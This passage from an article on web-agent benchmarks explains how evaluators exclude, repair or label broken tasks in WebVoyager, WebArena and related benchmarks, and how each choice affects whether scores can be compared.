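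Akkil and colleagues also changed the tasks. They estimate that a language model can easily answer about 15% of the original tasks from memory or with a simple search, such as finding the release date of the film *Guardians of the Galaxy Vol. 3*. They removed tasks that didn't really need a web agent and added harder ones. In one new task, the agent has to find Adobe's press release on its results for the fourth quarter of 2023 and report the earnings target for the next quarter. The requirement to use a named website also rules out some answers that would have passed before.

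Even if Operator had passed all of the easy 15% of tasks and failed all their replacements, its score would have dropped only from 87% to 72%. The rest of the gap would have to come from the required websites, stricter judging and any exclusions.

Differences in judging can easily change a score by that much. In *Fara-7B*, GPT-4o judged the agent's runs using the official WebVoyager instructions and passed 73.5%. The company Browserbase ran the same agent on the same task list, had people judge the results, and got 62%. Akkil and colleagues had people grade Operator against written guidelines, and they list OpenAI's own method as unknown. Their procedure was more generous in one respect, because a person could solve CAPTCHAs for the agent. They also allowed a new attempt after an external fault such as a website outage.

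The browser is unlikely to be the main cause. OpenAI tested the model in Operator's own browser, according to its *CUA eval extra information* (2025), and Akkil and colleagues also used Operator. But Operator and the websites may have changed between the two tests.

In the Fara-7B comparison, OpenAI's computer-use-preview, a related model for developers, passed 70.9% of the 595 tasks. This is much closer to 68.6% than to 87%, even though most of the tasks were the original ones and a language model judged the results. It suggests that OpenAI's score is hard to reproduce in other teams' setups, but the evidence is inconclusive because the model ran in Microsoft's software instead of Operator.

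The 68.6% is good evidence of how Operator performs on clearly worded tasks with a required website, but it isn't a corrected version of the 87%. Finding out how much each change contributed would require running Operator on the original and revised tasks in the same week, with the same people judging both.

### What an unbiased exclusion needs

A team that leaves tasks out first needs a rule for doing so, stated before it tests any agents. For example, the team could remove a task if two people, using the agent's tools and network, each confirm that the necessary page is missing or blocked. Teams will still discover some faults only when they read failed runs. They can use those runs to decide where to look, as long as they then apply the rule to every task with the same fault, including those the agent passed. If Apple has stopped showing a product's price, the team should remove every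 task about that price.

The team should also publish a list of the removed tasks, with a reason for each. Browser Use and Skyvern both released their lists. Skyvern also released the modified dataset, a record of every change and the full set of runs. To compare it with Browser Use, readers can therefore rescore Skyvern's runs on only the tasks that both teams kept. Readers can't calculate even the best and worst cases for Project Mariner and Operator, because they don't know how many tasks the developers removed.

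Every agent in a comparison has to be tested on the same tasks. *Fara-7B* compares seven models on the same 595 tasks, with the same step limit and the same rules for repeating runs after browser errors. Google reports a similar comparison alongside its self-reported scores, in which Browserbase tested the models on the same tasks and websites on the same day. Testing on the same day also removes most of the effect of changes to the websites.

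Akkil and colleagues want to extend this to published results. They argue that when a task becomes unachievable, the maintainers should formally remove it and recalculate every earlier score without it. This would keep a leaderboard consistent, but it works only if teams publish their result for each task. It would also discard valid results, since an agent may have completed the task while it was still possible. That is acceptable for comparing agents, because the same task is removed for all of them.

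Finally, teams should report the score over both the remaining tasks and the full benchmark, as Pham-Dinh and colleagues did for their specialist agent. The score on the remaining tasks gives a fairer picture of the agent if the exclusion list is sound, but readers also need the full-benchmark score in case the list removes too much.

Running the removed tasks costs little. Browser Use put the cost of running the dataset once with GPT-4o at about $250, so its 55 removed tasks would have added roughly $20. Running them also helps check whether they are really impossible. If an agent passes one, either the task is solvable or the judge made a mistake, and the team can open the recording to find out which.

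## Repairing and labelling tasks while keeping scores comparable

A task with an easily fixed error, such as a one-word typo in its answer key, is better repaired than removed. Repairs keep a benchmark at its full size and preserve the skills it tests. However, agents tested before a repair attempted a different task, so their scores may not be comparable with later ones. Evaluators can also leave a broken task unchanged, label the fault, and report scores with and without the labelled tasks.

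### What a repair changes

| Repair | Before | After | Can evaluators rescore old runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the answer key | "24 orders" | "21 orders" | Yes |
| Loosen the checker | Only "1.7km" passes | "1.7 km" passes too | Yes |
| Tighten the checker | An agent asked to retrieve data passes by opening the right page | It must also report that it retrieved data | Only if the run contains such a report |
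| Reword the instruction | "Show the most recent completed order" | "Show the most recent completed order page" | No |
| Renew the dates | A hotel in Bali from January 1 to January 4, 2024 | From 20 to 24 days after the test date | No |
| Replace the task | Find the men's 100 metres world record | Find Adobe's earnings target in a press release | No |

The corrected order count comes from *Surfer 2*. The looser checker and the new wording come from Yang and colleagues, and the tighter checker comes from ServiceNow. Akkil and colleagues made the last two repairs.

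A new answer key or checker doesn't affect what the agent did, so evaluators can apply it to stored runs and update every earlier score. If the instruction changes, the agent has to attempt the task again, because it might have acted differently with the new wording.

Some answer keys contradict the task's instructions. In one WebArena task, the agent must submit a code change and name Roshan Jossy as the reviewer, but the key listed Justin Armstrong. WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks chosen from the full benchmark, corrects this key. It reports 39 corrected tasks, although its published list has 38 entries. Of these, 22 change only the matching method, and the other 16 change the stored answer or the page the agent should reach.

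A corrected answer key can be right on one copy of a website and wrong on another. The original key gave the drive from Pittsburgh to Philadelphia as 5 hours 47 minutes, and WebArena-Lite changed it to 8 hours 33 minutes. The real drive takes about five hours, so the new figure presumably reflects the routes on the designers' copy of the map. A team whose copy calculates routes differently would need another key.

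Looser checkers reduce false failures but can let wrong answers through. For the question about the customer with the most cancelled orders, the original checker accepted only "Samantha Jones". WebArena-Lite accepts any answer that contains the name, so an agent could pass by listing every customer. Yang and colleagues split the required phrase "it broke after three days of use" into "broke" and "three days of use". More refund requests now pass, but a message saying nothing broke in the first three days of use would also satisfy that part of the check.

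Teams don't always agree on whether a task needs repair. Yang and colleagues found the checker for the coupon emails questionable but left it unchanged, because they changed only what they considered definite errors. For one of these tasks, WebArena-Lite instead checks the final page's address. An agent that submits the email may now pass, but so may one that opens the contact page and writes nothing.

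Two repairs of the same task can be incompatible. Several WebArena tasks ask for the command that copies a code project to the user's computer. The command includes the server's address, which depends on where the evaluators host the site. In one of these tasks, Yang and colleagues kept the original university server in the answer key, while WebArena-Lite's designers replaced it with "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, so a command that passes one version would fail the other. In another of these tasks, the *Surfer 2* team replaced the specific address in the key with a placeholder that should work on any copy of the site.

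Templates with relative dates save evaluators from repairing the same task every year, but they must be written carefully. The template for the Bali search covers four nights instead of the original three, which could change which hotels have rooms. The Louvre hotel task is for the weekend of March 3–5, 2024, but March 3 was a Sunday. A template for that task has to use the next suitable Friday, because adding a fixed number of days to the current date could give any day of the week.

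Replacing tasks changes a benchmark the most. Akkil and colleagues replaced easy tasks with harder ones and made the categories more equal in size, with 45 tasks for search engines and 35 for each other category. They renamed the benchmark Emergence WebVoyager, so readers can at least tell that its scores shouldn't be compared with those on the original.

### Repairs by the team being scored

Yang and colleagues list changes to 82 WebArena tasks, 10% of the benchmark, and the *Surfer 2* team corrected 71. Both teams were reporting results for their own agents. If a team finds faulty checkers by reading its own agent's failures, its repairs will mostly turn failures into passes, even if every repair is justified.

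Adding accepted synonyms to a checker can favor one agent. In one group of tasks, the agent had to write a forum post about how a technology could help a particular field, and the checker looked for the word "help". Yang and colleagues also allowed "assist", "benefit", "improve", "enhance", "transform" and "revolutionize". "Support" and "aid" are also reasonable but would still fail. If a team adds the words its own agent happened to use, the checker becomes fairer to that agent than to its competitors.

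Yang and colleagues published their runs and retested two older agents with the same websites and corrected checkers. AgentOccam's score of 43.1% is therefore comparable with the 33.3% they measured for SteP and the 16.5% for WebArena's original agent. The comparison with another agent, WebPilot, is weaker because its 37.2% comes from its own team's report, presumably with the original checkers.

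The paper also reports that AgentOccam wins with the original checkers, but according to a footnote, this means counting every changed task as a failure. That is stricter than the original scoring, because the original checkers would probably have passed some of those runs. The main results give only the corrected score. AgentOccam passed about 350 tasks, so counting all 82 changed tasks as failures would put its score between 33.0% and 43.1%. It would stay ahead of WebPilot only if fewer than 48 of its passes came from those tasks.

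*Surfer 2* reports scores of 69.6% with its 71 corrections and 67.4% without them, a difference of about 18 tasks. However, neither score uses the original string matching, which the team replaced with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 calls. By the paper's count, the benchmark had graded 176 tasks by checking for a phrase and 45 by requiring an exact match, together more than a quarter of its tasks. Comparing the two scores therefore shows the effect of the corrections but not that of the new judge, which could be larger.

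Gan and colleagues set a better example in their audit of WebArena-Lite. They kept the official score next to the corrected one and recorded the rule and evidence for each correction. Their results also show that one round of repairs may not be enough. WebArena-Lite's designers had already loosened many of its checkers, but the checkers still rejected 16% to 25% of reviewer-confirmed successes in each setting.

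### Rewordings that make a task easier

Akkil and colleagues criticise Skyvern for changing numerous WebVoyager tasks in ways that made them easier. They cite the cookie recipe task, where Skyvern lowered the required rating from five stars to 4.5. Every five-star recipe also meets the new condition, so the change can only help an agent.

The change would be easier to defend if no five-star recipe met the task's time limit any more. Even then, it would turn an unsolvable task into a fairly easy one, without restoring the search through several pages that made the original hard. One task accounts for only 0.16 percentage points of Skyvern's score on 635 tasks, so the total effect depends on how many changes were like this one, which readers can check in Skyvern's published record.

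One of the *Surfer 2* corrections may have accidentally made a task easier. The team replaced "around" with "near" for consistency in an instruction that is probably for WebArena's map. The map's search depends on the word "near", so an agent that copies the new instruction into the search box could get results immediately. Before the change, it might have had to discover the right word.

To check whether a rewording only clarifies a task, evaluators can run the same agent several times with each wording. They compare its pass rate under the new wording with its pass rate in the runs under the original wording where it chose the intended reading. If the rates are similar, the rewording has removed the ambiguity and changed little else. If the new rate is much higher, the task has probably become easier.

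### WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified*, the most thorough of these repairs, audited all 812 tasks, including those that agents usually pass, so it could find false passes as well as false failures.

Instead of looking for a substring, the new checkers convert each answer to a standard form for its type, such as a date, an amount of money or a web address, before comparing it with the key. In ServiceNow's example, the agent must report the number of orders in each month. It writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the checker converts these to full month names, so the answer matches the key. This needs no language model, so the same answer always gets the same verdict.

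Agents must also give their answers in fixed fields, with a status code and the type of operation they performed. This format allows the tighter check in the table above, which fails an agent that opens the right page but never retrieves the data.

For tasks that require more than an answer, the checker examines a recording of the traffic between the browser and the website. If the task is to open the user's to-do page, for instance, it looks for a request to that page's address. The check doesn't depend on the page's layout, so a redesign is less likely to break it. Evaluators can also rescore a recorded run without hosting the websites. They probably can't rescore most older WebArena runs this way, because those runs lack the structured reply and may lack the recording.

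However, network traffic doesn't record everything an agent does. Text that an agent types into a form but doesn't submit usually causes no request, so traffic alone can't confirm that an agent drafted one of the coupon emails. The checks can also fail agents that work in an unexpected way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that can operate a site through its programming interface instead of its pages. Baya would fail a task if it created the requested forum post without sending the browser request that the check requires. To grade both kinds of agent the same way, the researchers had to build a method that used WebArena's original outcome checks and the revised instructions from WebArena Verified.

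Each result file includes the task's revision number, the software version and two checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so any change to the file changes the code. If two results have the same checksums, they used the same task file and evaluation program. The checksums don't cover the websites. The project has fixed several faults in those too, so a complete description of a score should also name the version of the sites.

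WebArena Verified also reports an average over templates. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates filled in with different names, dates or products, so one mistake in a template can break several tasks. The five impossible tasks about driving and walking times probably arose this way. Averaging over templates counts each template once, so a faulty template with many tasks affects the score no more than a faulty template with one task.

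It is less clear how much the repairs help. The paper's abstract reports about 11% fewer false failures for one baseline agent, which it doesn't name. If that is a relative reduction, checkers that used to reject 100 correct runs would still reject 89, a small improvement given that Lù and colleagues found that official checkers missed 44% of successes. If it means 11 percentage points, the gain would be more consistent with the audits. The gain also depends on the agent, because one that already gave bare answers in the expected format would have had few false failures to remove.

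The benchmark's hard subset, WebArena Verified Hard, has 137 tasks in the paper and 258 in the release, so scores on it have to be reported with the version used. A score of 62% could mean 85 of 137 tasks or 160 of 258, with a margin of error of 8 or 6 points respectively. The paper says the subset cuts the cost of evaluation by 83%, which is also the share of tasks it leaves out. By that measure, the larger subset would cut it by about 68%.

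Teams already use different parts of the full benchmark as well. NorthCUA-Pro's 73.9% covers all 812 tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) covers 789, because its team couldn't download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 required. That omission could change a score by up to 2.8 points. The comparison with Baya uses 581 single-site tasks with feasible goals. Even if teams share the same repairs, their scores may not be comparable if they run different tasks or use different checkers.

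### Labelling a fault and keeping the task

When evaluators label a task, they leave its instruction, answer key and checker unchanged. They still run the task and record what is wrong with it, so anyone can calculate the score with or without it.

Suppose the evaluators label the 134 WebArena tasks that Miyai and colleagues judged faulty. An agent passes 440 of the 550 unlabelled tasks, 30 of the 59 with checker problems, and 5 of the 75 with annotation errors. Its scores would be:

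| Tasks counted | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 684 | 475 | 69.4% |
| Without the 75 annotation errors | 470 of 609 | 77.2% |
| Without any labelled tasks | 440 of 550 | 80.0% |

A reader who thinks the reviewers judged the checkers too harshly can use the middle row. If the team publishes the result for each task, readers can also disagree about individual tasks. None of this requires another run. WebTactix already has two such WebArena scores, with and without its 13 "N/A" tasks.

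Agents that keep attempting labelled tasks can also reveal mistakes in the labels. In OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, people had marked a request to change Chrome's interface language to Korean as infeasible because they saw no language selector. *Surfer 2* reports that its agent opened a terminal, changed the setting with system commands and restarted Chrome. The team left this and similar successes out of its success rate, but this one is still good evidence that the label was wrong, or should at least have said "infeasible through Chrome's own menus".

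A useful label gives the fault, the setup, the date and the evidence, so that another team knows what to test for itself.

The main danger of labelling tasks is that a team will calculate its score with each combination of labelled tasks left out and advertise the highest. Three kinds of label are enough to give eight possible scores. A benchmark's maintainers can prevent this by choosing the headline score in advance and requiring teams to report the score on all tasks next to it. Labelling a broken task also doesn't replace the test of the skill it was meant to measure, so a benchmark with many labelled tasks still needs repairs.

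### Maintaining a benchmark over several years

Maintainers of live benchmarks have to decide what happens to old scores when tasks break. Online-Mind2Web's maintainers replace broken tasks with others of similar difficulty, which keeps the total at 300. But a replacement can raise an agent's score even if the agent hasn't improved. If the 36 tasks they updated in November 2025 had all been unsolvable, and an agent could pass 60% of the new versions, its score would have risen by 7.2 percentage points. It is also hard to confirm that a new task is as difficult as the old one, because nobody can run the old one any more, though stored runs from before it broke would help.

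Akkil and colleagues propose removing broken tasks and recalculating earlier scores, but this shrinks the benchmark. If a fifth of the remaining tasks broke each year, a set of 300 would fall to about 154 in three years, and the margin of error would grow by around 40%. The rule therefore works best when replacement tasks are added in a new version.

Another option is to archive each version of the benchmark, so that old scores stay attached to the tasks that produced them and don't need to be recalculated. If the benchmark is self-hosted, the archive can include the websites, so new agents can still attempt an old version and be compared with earlier ones. *WebArena Verified* allows this by keeping the original task file alongside the repaired one. For a live benchmark, an archived task list is less useful because it doesn't preserve the websites.

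Scores from two versions of a live benchmark can still be compared. Online-Mind2Web's November update left 264 tasks unchanged, so old and new agents can be compared on those if their teams published results for each task. The maintainers could also run an older agent on the new version. If it scores five points higher than it did on the old version, a new agent that beats the older agent's original score by a similar margin may not be much more capable. Both comparisons are rough, because the update might help some agents more than others and the websites behind the unchanged tasks may have changed.

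### Choosing between the remedies

When a task has a wrong answer key or a faulty checker, repairing it is usually the best choice. The task itself works, so dropping it would lose a good test, and evaluators can rescore old runs. The main drawback is the time needed for review. At ten minutes a task, auditing all of WebArena would take about 135 hours, not counting repairs. To limit bias, someone outside the team being scored should approve the new checker, and evaluators should apply it to every agent's passes as well as its failures.

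Vague instructions are harder to fix because any new wording requires new runs. It makes sense to label these tasks in the current version and reword them in the next. If the checker can accept answers based on any reasonable reading, evaluators may not need to reword the instruction.

Some unsolvable tasks can't be repaired. Updating the dates will fix a hotel search whose dates have passed, but rewording a task won't help if it depends on a page that the company has deleted. Leaving such a task out of the headline score is fair if the evidence is good, and labelling it lets others correct the decision later. Tasks that fail because a site blocks access should almost always be labelled instead of permanently excluded, since the next team may be able to reach the site.

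Excluding broken tasks takes the least work, so it suits a team in a hurry. Readers can calculate the largest effect exclusion could have on the score if they know how many tasks were removed, and they can do the same for repairs if the team lists every task it changed. For example, if a team repairs 82 of 812 tasks, the repairs can change the score by at most 10.1 percentage points. Labelling takes as much reviewing as exclusion and also requires the team to run the broken tasks, but it leaves the least room for hidden bias because readers can see the scores with and without those tasks.

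Whichever remedy a team chooses, it can report the result in a line or two. A hypothetical example is "70.0% on all 812 tasks of WebArena Verified 2.0.0, with the official checkers; 73.1% without 40 tasks labelled as faulty before testing."
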